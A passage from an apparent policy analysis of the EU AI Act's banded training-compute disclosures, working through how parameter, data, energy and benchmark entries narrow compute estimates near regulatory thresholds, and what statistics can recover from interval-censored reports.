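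The same problem arises if the counting rules change but the threshold doesn't. The Commission says its list of compute that developers may leave out could change as technology evolves. A developer can update an itemised exact figure by adding or subtracting the affected compute, but can't adjust a band this way.

Aligned bands also give no warning as a developer approaches a threshold. If developers round down, they report 10^24 for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and also for one trained with 9.9 × 10^24, which a short extra training stage would take over the 10^25 threshold. Rounding to the nearest power of ten does give a warning, because the entry changes to 10^25 at about a third of the threshold, but the entry then doesn't change when the model crosses it.

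The AI Office loses little from banding because it has more precise figures. National authorities would notice that a model had crossed a threshold only when its entry changed from one version of the form to the next. The date on each version would show roughly when the model crossed, but not precisely enough to check whether the developer notified the Commission within two weeks.

### Combining parameters and data

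The compute entry is one of several that limit what a model's training compute can be. The right formula converts each entry into an interval for training compute. If the assumptions are correct, the true value lies where all the intervals overlap. This overlap can't be wider than the narrowest interval and is often much narrower.

Take a model with an entry of 100 to 500 billion parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens. At one significant figure, the token count is between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10^13. For a dense model, six times parameters times tokens gives:

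- at least 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP
- at most 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer reports training compute as 10^25, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25, and half of that range is below the 10^25 threshold on a log scale. The parameter and token ranges narrow it to between 9 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25, nearly all of which is above the threshold. If parameters and tokens are spread evenly over their ranges on a log scale, the chance that the model is below the threshold falls from a half to about 1 per cent.

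This conclusion depends on the model being dense. If the model is a mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, the same entries give 9 × 10^23 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The overlap with the compute entry is then 3.2 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^24, all of it below the threshold, which leads to the opposite conclusion. The form has short fields for the model's architecture and design, so an authority may learn that it is a mixture of experts, but developers don't have to state what share of the parameters is used for each token.

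The benchmark entry can fill that gap. It gives the compute that the model used on a task that the developer describes, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training compute is about

C ≈ 3 × F × D

where F is the benchmark compute per token and D the number of training tokens. The total number of parameters is no longer needed.

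A dense model with 200 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 300 billion, of which 30 billion are active, would use about 2.4 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP respectively if each were trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. These totals are on opposite sides of the threshold, but the two models would have the same parameter band, the same token count and, if the developers round to the nearest power of ten, the same compute entry. Their benchmark figures for 100,000 generated tokens would differ, at 4.0 × 10^16 FLOP for the dense model and 6.0 × 10^15 for the mixture of experts. The formula puts training compute between 1.8 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the dense model and between 2.7 and 4.5 × 10^24 for the mixture of experts.

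The benchmark has its own weaknesses. Developers choose the task, and a task with very long texts requires operations that the simple formula leaves out. A developer that estimates the figure from how long its chips ran, without correcting for their low utilisation, will overestimate it. The task description should make it possible to spot the worst cases.

The token count can cause a much larger error. The form has a field for the size of the dataset, which equals the number of training tokens only if the model went through the data once. The Commission gives the example of a model that went through its 61 billion tokens 164 times. An estimate from that model's parameter band and a data size of 6 × 10^10 tokens would be at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, while its compute entry would be 10^23 FLOP.

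Comparing the two intervals can also catch mistakes, because if they don't overlap, at least one assumption must be wrong. In this case, the gap implies that the developer repeated the data at least 50 times. The form's description of the training process is a natural place to mention repetition, and its sample text includes the number of passes for each stage.

The formulas also leave out reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, which both count towards the EU threshold and can only add to the total. If parameters and tokens alone put a model above 10^25, it is fairly safe to conclude that the model crossed the threshold. An estimate just below 10^25 is much weaker evidence that it did not.

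### Why duration says little

A training run's duration is a poor guide to its compute without the number of chips, as two runs of similar length show. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Apertus run, which took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips. Lucie 7B, a smaller French model, also took about three months to train but used only 574,564 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many (*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, 2026). Its seven billion parameters and roughly 2.3 trillion training tokens suggest a training compute of about 10^23 FLOP, about a seventieth of Apertus's.

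Both runs also lasted close to three months, the boundary between the form's one-to-three-month and three-to-six-month bands, so a few days more or less would change which band they fall in. Developers have to describe which period they measured, and including restarts and pauses could easily move a run into the higher band.

Short durations don't rule out large models either. Companies have announced data centres with 100,000 chips. If these were Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in a month. A model reported as taking "less than 1 month" to train could therefore be at any of the thresholds in force. A small laboratory, meanwhile, could train for more than six months and stay under 10^23 FLOP.

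Energy and duration together can be used to estimate the size of the cluster. A run that used 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in one to three months drew about 2.3 to 6.9 megawatts on average. At 560 watts per chip, that is roughly 4,000 to 12,000 chips. But knowing the cluster size doesn't narrow the compute estimate any further, because the total energy already reflects both the number of chips and the time they ran.

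### What energy reveals

Energy is more useful because dividing it by the power of one chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into compute.

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model gives a real example of how energy use converts to training compute. Its developers estimated that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, and assumed 560 watts for each GH200 module, which combines an H100-class chip with a CPU. That works out to about 5 GWh for 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 7.4 GWh for 10^25 FLOP at the same rate.

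The rate depends heavily on how well a developer uses its chips. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of training on supercomputers, used an advertised peak of 989 trillion operations a second for the same hardware and cited an Nvidia benchmark in which the hardware sustained 813 trillion. The benchmark ran large matrix multiplications, which are close to the ideal workload, so a real training run should be slower. The table assumes 560 watts per module throughout.

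| Speed, as a share of peak | Energy for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 82% (Nvidia's benchmark) | 1.9 GWh |
| 60% | 2.6 GWh |
| 40% | 3.9 GWh |
| 21% (implied by the 90-day Apertus estimate) | 7.4 GWh |
| 20% | 7.9 GWh |

If utilisation is between 20 and 60 per cent, the usual range for language models, an energy figure narrows compute to within a factor of three (0.48 log10 units), compared with a factor of ten for the decade band. On this hardware, a model that took more than 7.9 GWh to train is above the EU's threshold, and one that took less than 2.6 GWh is below it. Energy figures are especially useful for ruling out a crossing, because physical limits on speed apply however skilled the developer is. However, 8-bit training has a higher peak speed and could halve the energy needed.

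An authority has to know the chip to estimate compute from energy use. EngGPT2's developers used Nvidia A100s, an older model with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, and averaged 21 per cent of that peak, or about 66 trillion. Apertus averaged about 210 trillion per module on the 90-day estimate. Each megawatt-hour therefore produced less compute for EngGPT2 than for Apertus, unless an A100 drew less than a third as much power as an Apertus module. Only the AI Office is entitled to know how many days each type of hardware ran, but national authorities can also ask how a developer calculated its energy figure. A developer that multiplied GPU-hours by watts, as Apertus's did, would probably name the chip in its explanation.

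Utilisation can also fall outside the usual range. If Lucie trained on 2.3 trillion tokens in total, its chips averaged about 5 per cent of their peak speed over the whole campaign. Someone who assumed at least 20 per cent would estimate from the chip-hours that training used at least 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about four times the actual amount, and would wrongly place the model well above the 10^23 threshold.

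The biggest uncertainty may be what developers include in the energy figure. *Apertus 1.5* reports 1.1 GWh for its logged production runs, which excludes post-training, evaluation, experiments and idle time, and 5 GWh for the whole project. Compute estimates based on these two figures would differ by a factor of more than four. A figure measured at the electricity meter would also include cooling, which a figure based on the chips alone would leave out.

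An official EU method for estimating energy would make the figures easier to compare, but it doesn't seem close. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had moved the method down its list of priorities for the year. Until then, developers may choose their own method as long as they describe it.

### All the entries together

Apertus illustrates how much the combination can show. Free and open-source models like it are exempt from the form, but its developers published most of the numbers the form requires. Suppose they had filled it in, rounded compute to the nearest power, and used a benchmark of 100,000 generated tokens.

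| Entries used | What an authority would read | Compute this allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Parameters and data | 50–100 billion; 2 × 10^13 tokens | 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Energy, with 20–60% utilisation | 5.0 × 10^3 megawatt-hours | 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Benchmark and data | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP; 2 × 10^13 tokens | 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 |
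| Overlap of all four | | 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 |

The overlap spans a factor of 1.7, compared with ten for the compute entry alone, and it contains the true value of 6.74 × 10^24. It doesn't quite settle whether Apertus crossed the threshold, because a small part of it is above 10^25. This uncertainty comes from rounding the token count. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, which rounds to 20 trillion at one significant figure, and a reported 20 trillion could mean anything from 15 to 25 trillion. If the token count were reported to two significant figures, the benchmark and the data would put the model between 5.9 and 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, clearly under the threshold though slightly below the developers' own estimate.

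If the developers had rounded compute down instead, the entry of 10^24 would have been enough to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. Readers could then have used the other entries to check that result and to see that the model was already at more than 60 per cent of the threshold.

An authority may not be able to collect all these entries, since it can request only what its task strictly requires. One checking a medical device, for example, may struggle to explain why it needs the training energy. If it obtains them all, an estimate like this would be good enough for deciding whether to refer a possible missed notification to the AI Office. The decade band may not keep a developer's training compute secret from anyone who also has the energy, data and benchmark entries.

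## What can be estimated from data known only in intervals?

A single banded entry either places a model on one side of a threshold or leaves its side uncertain. A collection of entries can also show how many models exceed a threshold, how much compute a typical model uses and how widely models vary. Statisticians call such data interval-censored, meaning that each value is known only to lie between two limits. An analyst can answer some questions from the bands alone. The rest require an assumption about how values are distributed inside the bands, and the answer may depend heavily on that assumption.

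Take 40 hypothetical models whose developers all rounded their training compute down to a power of ten.

| Entry | Range in log10 units | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22 to 23 | 3 |
| 10^23 | 23 to 24 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 24 to 25 | 14 |
| 10^25 | 25 to 26 | 10 |
| 10^26 | 26 to 27 | 3 |

### Midpoints and likelihoods

The quickest way to analyse these entries is to place every model at the midpoint of its band on the log scale, so the ten models in the 10^25 band all count as 25.5. This gives an average of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 1.05.

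The alternative is to use the bands as they are. Let F(x) be the share of all such models with a value of x or less. The probability that a model falls in the band from a to b is then F(b) − F(a), wherever in the band it lies. Multiplying these probabilities for all 40 models gives the likelihood:

L = [F(23) − F(22)]^3 × [F(24) − F(23)]^10 × [F(25) − F(24)]^14 × [F(26) − F(25)]^10 × [F(27) − F(26)]^3

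An analyst chooses a family of curves for F, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), and finds the curve in that family that makes L largest. Here the best normal curve has a mean of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 1.01. It predicts 15.2 models in the middle band, 9.7 in each band next to it and 2.5 in each outer band, close to the actual counts of 14, 10 and 3.

The two methods agree on the average, but midpoints slightly exaggerate the spread. Sheppard's correction gives the size of the error. For bands of equal width h, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) calculated from midpoints is too large by about h²/12. Here h is 1 and the midpoint variance is 1.10. Subtracting 1/12 gives 1.017, or a standard deviation of 1.01, the same as from the likelihood.

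The correction accounts for two effects of using midpoints. In a bell-shaped distribution, more of the values in each band lie on the side nearer the centre, so the midpoints are too far out, which adds about twice h²/12 to the variance. Using midpoints also removes the variation within each band, which subtracts h²/12.

If there is no crowding, Sheppard's correction goes in the wrong direction. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, found that when a signal spread evenly over its range is optimally reduced to a fixed number of levels, the average squared error is the signal's variance divided by the square of the number of levels. Suppose models are spread evenly on a log scale from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The true variance is 1.33, and the error with four equal bands is 1.33/16, or 1/12. Placing each model at its band's midpoint gives a variance of 1.25, which is already too small,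 and Sheppard's correction lowers it further, to 1.17.

Sheppard's correction also fails when the bands are wide compared with the spread of the data. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 units and the mean is in the middle of a decade, about 90 per cent of models have the same entry, and the corrected standard deviation is 0.11. If the mean is on the edge between two decades, the models split evenly between two entries, and the corrected value is 0.41.

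The correction requires a single band width, h, so it doesn't suit the EU form's uneven parameter bands. The likelihood uses each band's edges, so it handles unequal widths without adjustment. Its estimates still depend on the chosen curve, and a smooth curve would fit badly if many developers stopped just below a threshold.

Midpoints can be good enough in favourable conditions. Maarten (2007), in a post to a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, simulated banded data and compared the results of using the exact values, the midpoints of the logged bands and the interval likelihood. All three seemed to work, but Maarten had created the data to suit the model, and warned that results from midpoints become sensitive to the values chosen for the lowest and highest bands.

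### How much information survives

Banding data reduces the precision of an estimate in the same way as having fewer exact reports. If banded data keep 64 per cent of the information about an average, 100 banded reports give as precise an estimate of it as 64 exact ones.

The statistician David Cox studied this loss for the normal distribution in 1957, as Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, recount. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, showed that Cox's problem and several others are mathematically the same, and gave a general formula for the information that a set of cut points keeps. For the mean of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the share is the sum over all bands of

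[φ(a) − φ(b)]² / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)]

where a and b are the band's edges, measured in standard deviations from the mean, φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. For a single edge at the mean, the sum is 2/π, or 64 per cent.

Max's table of squared errors gives the same quantity for the best possible band edges, because the information lost by banding is exactly the variation within the bands. For two to six bands, the errors are 0.363, 0.190, 0.118, 0.080 and 0.058 of the variance, so the bands keep 64, 81, 88, 92 and 94 per cent of the information. Three well-placed bands are therefore already quite good, and a sixth adds little.

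The band widths don't have to be exactly right either. Max also calculated the best bands of equal width, and with six of them the error was 0.061, compared with 0.058 when the widths could vary. The decade bands in the example keep about 92 per cent of the information about the mean, so the 40 entries estimate it about as precisely as 37 exact figures would.

Badly placed bands can lose nearly all the information. A single edge keeps 64 per cent of it at the mean, 44 per cent at one standard deviation away, 13 per cent at two and 1.5 per cent at three. If the lowest edge is two standard deviations above the mean, adding infinitely many bands above it raises the share only from 13.1 to 13.4 per cent, because almost all the models are still in the bottom band.

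Decade bands would lose most of the information about a group of similar models. If the models' compute were centred on the middle of a decade, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units (a factor of 1.6), the bands would keep only about 10 per cent of the information. Choosing good band edges requires some idea of the average and spread in advance, and edges that suit one group of models may not suit another, or the same developers' models a few years later.

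### When developers choose how coarsely to report

Some entries on the EU form let a developer choose how precisely to report, whereas fixed bands do not. The entry for data size, for example, sets only a minimum number of digits, so a developer can give more. If that choice depends on the number itself, the precision of a report also provides information about the number, and an analysis that ignores this can produce wrong estimates.

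Suppose a form lets developers report either a single decade of compute (10^24 to 10^25 or 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP) or a wide band covering both. Of 100 models in that range, 60 are below the 10^25 threshold and 40 are above it. Developers report the decade for all 60 models below the threshold, but report the wide band for half of those above it. The authority then receives 60 reports of the lower decade, 20 of the upper decade and 20 of the wide band.

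A standard method for such mixed reports comes from Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*. It finds the distribution with the highest likelihood without assuming a bell curve or any other shape. The calculation goes in steps:

1. Start with any guess, such as half the models in each decade.
2. Divide the wide reports between the decades in proportion to the guess. The 20 wide reports become 10 and 10, which makes the totals 70 and 30.
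3. Use the new totals as the next guess. The wide reports now divide into 14 and 6, which makes 74 and 26.
4. Repeat until the totals stop changing.

The totals settle at 75 and 25. Turnbull proved that the procedure leads to the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the authority would still conclude that 25 per cent of the models are above the threshold when the true share is 40 per cent. A million reports from developers with the same habits would give the same wrong answer.

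The method treats a wide report as if it showed only that the value is somewhere in the wide band. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, worked out when this is legitimate. Their main condition is that the data are "coarsened at random", meaning that the chance of getting a particular report is the same for every value it covers (*Robust Probability Updating*, 2015). In the example, the chance of a wide report is zero for a model below the threshold and one half for a model above it, so the condition fails. A second condition is that the quantities describing how developers choose their precision are separate from those describing compute.

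If each developer had chosen the wide band with a probability of one quarter, whatever its compute, the authority would have received an average of 45 and 30 reports in the two narrow bands and 25 in the wide one. Turnbull's method would then divide the wide reports 60 to 40 between the narrow bands and give the right answer. Fixed bands that don't overlap always meet the condition, because every value in a band produces the same report.

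The university lecture notes *Missing data lecture 9* give an everyday example of failure. Some smokers report the exact number of cigarettes they smoke a day, while others round to whole packs. If heavier smokers are more likely to round, an analyst has to model the rounding together with the number smoked. An AI regulator would have to do the same with developers' reporting habits, which it probably knows much less about.

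Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, proved that the main condition is equivalent to what he calls "fair evidence", which means that a reader can learn from a report only that the value is somewhere in it. The wide reports in the example fail this condition, because anyone who knew the developers' habits would know that all 20 models were above the threshold. An authority that doesn't know their habits can safely conclude only that between 20 and 40 per cent of the models are above it.

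Some sets of bands make the condition impossible to meet. *Robust Probability Updating* gives the example of a die roll reported as either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". A roll of 1 can produce only the first report, so the condition requires 3 and 4 always to produce that report too. But a roll of 5 can produce only the second, so 3 and 4 would also always have to produce the second. If a coin toss decides what to report after a 3 or a 4, then given the report "1 to 4", 1 and 2 are each twice as likely as either 3 or 4. The condition would also fail on a form that offered both "10^23 to 10^25" and "10^24 to 10^26", even if developers were not trying to hide anything.

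An authority can't easily check the condition from the reports alone. Jaeger found that reports can contradict it if the analyst assumes a family of distributions for the true values, but then it's hard to know whether the condition or the assumed family is wrong.

### What stays unknown inside a band

Even when every developer uses the same fixed bands, the reports don't show where values lie within a band. Turnbull proved this by showing that the likelihood depends on the cumulative distribution function only at the edges of the intervals. Any two distributions that agree there therefore have the same likelihood, and his estimate is undefined between the edges.

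Some shares can therefore be estimated from the 40 entries much better than others. Thirteen of the models are above 10^25 FLOP, so the estimated share is 32.5 per cent with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a hundred times as many reports would cut that error to a tenth. The share above 3 × 10^25 FLOP is between 7.5 and 32.5 per cent, because anywhere from none to all of the ten models in the 10^25 band could be above that number. More reports would make the two limits more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

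Econometricians call this partial identification. In *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, Tamer (2010) argues that data and assumptions may narrow a quantity to a range without fixing one value, so what they reveal about it shouldn't be treated as a yes-or-no question. The table compares what can be estimated from the 40 entries alone with what the fitted normal curve adds, leaving out sampling error.

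| Quantity | No assumed shape | Normal curve on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 10^25 FLOP | 32.5% | 31% |
| Share above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.5% to 32.5% | 17% |
| Median | 10^24 to 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Mean of the logs | 24.0 to 25.0 | 24.5 |
| Standard deviation of the logs | 0.68 to 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Average compute in FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

All the extra precision in the right-hand column comes from the curve. Five band counts are enough to rule out a grossly wrong curve, but not to distinguish the normal curve from one that gives the same counts with every value next to a band edge.

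Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from the ranges. *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters* discusses how to allow for both. For the mean of the logs, a 95 per cent confidence interval from 40 reports runs from about 23.7 to 25.3. With 4,000 reports in the same proportions, it would run from 23.97 to 25.03, and no number of reports could make it narrower than one unit.

We can estimate how values are distributed inside the bands if the band edges vary. Turnbull's examples include inspections that show only whether an event has already happened. Inspections that all fall on the same few dates cannot show how events are distributed between those dates, but if the dates differ from case to case, they eventually cover the whole period.

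A regulator could ask each developer only whether its compute exceeded a number chosen at random for that developer. With enough answers, it could estimate the share of models above any value. Turnbull called it an "open question" how his estimator behaves as the number of intervals grows, and Gentleman and Geyer (1993) later gave a condition under which it converges to the true distribution.

However, the estimate converges slowly. Piet Groeneboom and Jon Wellner showed in the early 1990s that with one inspection per case, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of cases, instead of the usual 1/n^(1/2). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many reports instead of four times as many.

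A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. To estimate the share of models above 3 × 10^25, the regulator has to rely on answers to questions about numbers within some distance w of it. There are about n × w such answers, so the random error is proportional to 1/√(nw). Because the questions are about slightly different numbers, they add a second error proportional to w. Increasing w reduces the first error but increases the second, and the total is smallest when the two are about equal. At that point w³ is proportional to 1/n, so the error is proportional to 1/n^(1/3).

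If a band's edge is fixed, every report shows which side of it the model is on. A fixed edge at the threshold is therefore better than varying edges for a regulator that cares about only one threshold.

### Comparisons and regressions

Analysts often want to know how compute varies with something else, such as a developer's country or budget. This is a regression with a banded outcome. Stewart (1983), in *On Least Squares Estimation when the Dependent Variable is Grouped*, studied the case where the outcome is a linear function of the other variables and showed that ordinary regression gives biased results.

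The direction of the bias can depend on where the data fall in the bands. Suppose the log10 of compute is normally distributed in each of two countries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and averages that differ by 0.2. If the averages are 24.4 and 24.6, most models in both countries fall in the same band, and the difference estimated from band midpoints is only 0.14. If the averages are 24.9 and 25.1, many models fall on opposite sides of a band edge, and the estimated difference is 0.26.

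Stewart used the interval likelihood, with the mean of the normal curve depending on the explanatory variables. The analyst can find the best fit by repeating ordinary regressions. Each round replaces each banded value with its expected value, given the band and the current estimates, and then refits the line. Stata's *intreg* command now fits this kind of model directly and accepts a mixture of exact values, bands and open-ended ranges.

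*OLS versus ML estimation of non-market resource values* compared midpoints with the interval likelihood on data from a survey that gave people a card listing sums of money and asked which they would pay for a natural resource. Depending on the design of the card, midpoints could give biased estimates and misleading conclusions about which variables mattered.

With enough data, the interval likelihood would give the true difference of 0.2 between the two countries in both cases, if compute follows a normal curve. Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, asked what can be learned without restricting how values are distributed inside the bands. The average of a banded outcome must lie between the average lower edge and the average upper edge. With decade bands, this range is always one unit wide.

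Comparing two groups doubles the uncertainty. When their midpoint averages differ by 0.14, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.86 to 1.14, so the bands alone don't show which country's models use more compute. They would show this only if the midpoint averages were more than one unit apart.

Manski and Tamer also considered the reverse case, in which the explanatory variable is banded and the outcome is exact. They made three assumptions:

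- The true value lies inside its reported band.
- The average outcome never falls as the true value rises (or never rises as it falls).
- Once the true value is known, the band gives no further information about the average outcome.

The last assumption holds for fixed bands because a model's compute determines which band is reported. It could fail if developers choose how precisely to report and more capable developers choose differently from others.

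Suppose the 40 models take a test on which average scores don't fall as compute rises, and the averages in the five bands, from lowest to highest compute, are 20, 35, 50, 62 and 70. Models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then score between 35 and 62 on average. The lower limit is the average for the 10^23 band, whose models all used less compute, and the upper limit is the average for the 10^25 band, whose models all used more. The average of 50 in the 10^24 band doesn't narrow this range, because that band contains models on both sides of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

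The bounds are tighter at a band edge. Every model in the 10^24 band used less than 10^25 FLOP and every model in the next band used at least that much, so the average score at 10^25 is between 50 and 62. Likewise, the average at 10^24 is between 35 and 50. The gain from ten times as much compute is therefore between 0 and 27 points. A straight line through the midpoints would give a gain of 12 or 13 points, which may be right, but the bands don't rule out either extreme.

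If a threshold is a band edge, comparing the models above and below it requires none of these assumptions. The 13 models above 10^25 average 63.8 and the other 27 average 41.1, a difference of 22.7 points, which is the same as it would be with exact compute figures. A regulator can therefore use aligned bands to check whether its threshold separates more capable models from less capable ones. It is much harder to tell whether a different threshold would do better.

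### Bands without an outer limit

Open-ended top bands, like those on the EU form, remove the upper limits on these estimates. If the top compute entry in the example were "10^26 or more", the lower limit for the mean of the logs would still be 24.0, but there would be no upper limit, because any of the three models in that band could have used any amount of compute from 10^26 FLOP up. The same is true of the standard deviation and of average compute in FLOP.

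The median can still be estimated because it depends only on the order of the models. Thirteen models are below the 10^24 band and 14 are in it, so the median is between 10^24 and 10^25, however large the top three models are. Every percentile up to the 92nd can be estimated for the same reason, as can the share of models above any threshold up to 10^26. The median would have no upper limit only if more than half of the models were in the open-ended band.

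The interval likelihood can still be calculated when the top band is open-ended, because the probability of being in that band is 1 − F(26). Stewart assumed that both end bands were open. But with an open top band, estimates for the largest models depend on the assumed curve, and different curves can give very different answers.

The estimated average can depend heavily on the distribution assumed. The Pareto distribution, a common choice for large incomes, assumes that the share of cases above x falls in proportion to x^−α. In the example, 13 models are above 10^25 FLOP and three are above 10^26, so α is log10(13/3), or 0.64. The average of all values above a limit m is m × α/(α − 1) if α is more than 1, and infinite otherwise. A Pareto tail fitted to these two counts therefore has an infinite average, while the normal curve fitted earlier to the same counts puts average compute at 4.7 ×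 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate of α is fragile because it depends on so few models. If only one of the 13 models, rather than three, were above 10^26 FLOP, α would be 1.11 and the models above 10^25 would average about 10^26 FLOP. Information from outside the form may be more reliable than either curve. If an authority knew from the chip supply that no developer could have used more than 10^27 FLOP, the mean of the logs would again be at most 25.0.

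## Can banded reports show trends in compute and capability?

A regulator may want to know how many models are above a threshold, how fast training compute is growing, and how fast models are becoming more capable. Bands aligned with the threshold give an exact count of the models above it. They also give a usable estimate of compute growth across the industry, though a poor one for a single developer. They show little about capability, but exact compute figures wouldn't show much more.

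### Counting models above a threshold

An authority with aligned bands can count the models above a threshold by adding up entries, and can track the trend by repeating the count every year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number for the two main thresholds, starting from Epoch AI's estimates for publicly available models.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
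|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast assumes that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, with 40 per cent of it going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that. It divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers did between 2017 and 2023. In those years, the models in each tenfold size band together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below. Each model also used about ten times as much, so the bands contained roughly the same number of models. This gives some support to the assumption that models are spread evenly on a log scale, at least for the well-known models in the data.

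These numbers are a forecast and don't translate directly into the number of models the AI Act covers. Some models are available only in China, for example, while companies that modify a model may add to the total. The data also leave out models that weren't notable enough to include, so Kumar and Manning consider their medians closer to lower bounds. The starting count is also uncertain because it depends on outside estimates of compute. MLex reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP, but gave no exact count.

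For tracking trends, a band based on the developer's own figure is better than an outsider's guess that looks precise. Bands that each span a factor of ten would also test another part of the forecast, the share of models above 10^25 FLOP that are also above 10^26. That share was about 7 per cent in April 2025, and the median forecasts imply that it will be about half by the end of 2028.

Aligned bands don't work for a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. If the largest run is reported in the 10^27 band, the threshold is somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27. An authority would know that the rule covers every model in the 10^27 band, but not which models it covers in the band below.

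### The growth of training compute

Training compute for leading models grew by about four to five times a year over the decade to 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis that Kumar and Manning cite. Growth has been less regular since then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, partly because developers lacked the chips.

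The older trend, growth of 4.5 times a year, still works as an example. That is 0.65 log10 units a year, so a developer on that trend moves up one tenfold band about every 18 months. Suppose the developer releases a model every six months and rounds compute down.

| Month | Training compute (FLOP) | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 12 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
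| 18 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 24 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 30 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 36 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |

After a year, the three identical entries are consistent with almost anything from a tenfold fall to a tenfold rise. After three years, a reader who assumes a constant growth rate can put bounds on that rate. Compute was below 10^26 in month 12 and at least 10^27 in month 36, so it grew more than tenfold in two years, or more than 3.2 times a year. It was at least 10^25 in month 0 and below 10^27 in month 30, so it grew less than a hundredfold in two and a half years, or less than 6.3 times a year. The true rate of 4.5 times a year is in that range, but so are rates that would lead to very different levels of compute a few years later.

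An authority can estimate a trend better with reports from many developers, because different models are at different points in their bands. Analysts usually fit a straight line to the log of compute against release date. The standard error of the slope is proportional to the scatter of models around the line. Placing each model at its band's midpoint adds an error with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 units (about a factor of three), the total variance rises from 0.25 to 0.333, and the standard error rises by 15 per cent. If the scatter is 0.2 units, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.123, and the standard error rises by about 75 per cent.

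The table applies this to 40 models released evenly over three years, with true growth of 4.5 times a year.

| Scatter around the trend | 95% interval, exact figures | 95% interval, decade bands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 3.0 to 6.8 times a year | 2.8 to 7.2 times a year |
| 0.2 units | 3.8 to 5.3 times a year | 3.4 to 6.0 times a year |

Banding hardly matters when models vary a lot around the trend, because that variation already makes the estimate of the trend imprecise. When models stay close to the trend, an authority needs about three times as many banded reports as exact ones to estimate it with the same precision.

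This calculation treats banding errors as independent random noise, which isn't quite true. Models near the bottom of a band are below its midpoint and those near the top are above it, so similar models have errors in the same direction. With a scatter of 0.5 units, the errors nearly cancel, and the average midpoint rises at a rate within 2 per cent of the true one wherever the trend is in a band. With a scatter of 0.2 units, it rises at about a fifth of the true rate when the trend is in the middle of a band and at twice the true rate when the trend crosses an edge.

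The problem is worst when every model is exactly on the trend. If the trend then crosses a band edge midway through 18 months of data, the fitted line shows about 9.5-fold growth a year instead of 4.5-fold. If all 18 months of data fall in one band, the line shows no growth. Interval regression removes this bias if the scatter around the trend is normally distributed, but it can't restore the lost precision.

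A more basic problem for a national authority is that the models it had reason to ask about may not be typical of those released each year.

### How long a change stays hidden

If a developer stops increasing its compute just after entering a band, its reported band will look normal for 18 months, because it wouldn't have changed sooner on the old trend. If its compute instead starts growing 20-fold a year, double the old rate on a log scale, the reported band changes after nine months. The reader also has to wait for the next release after that date, and can't tell exactly when the developer entered the band, only that it happened between two releases.

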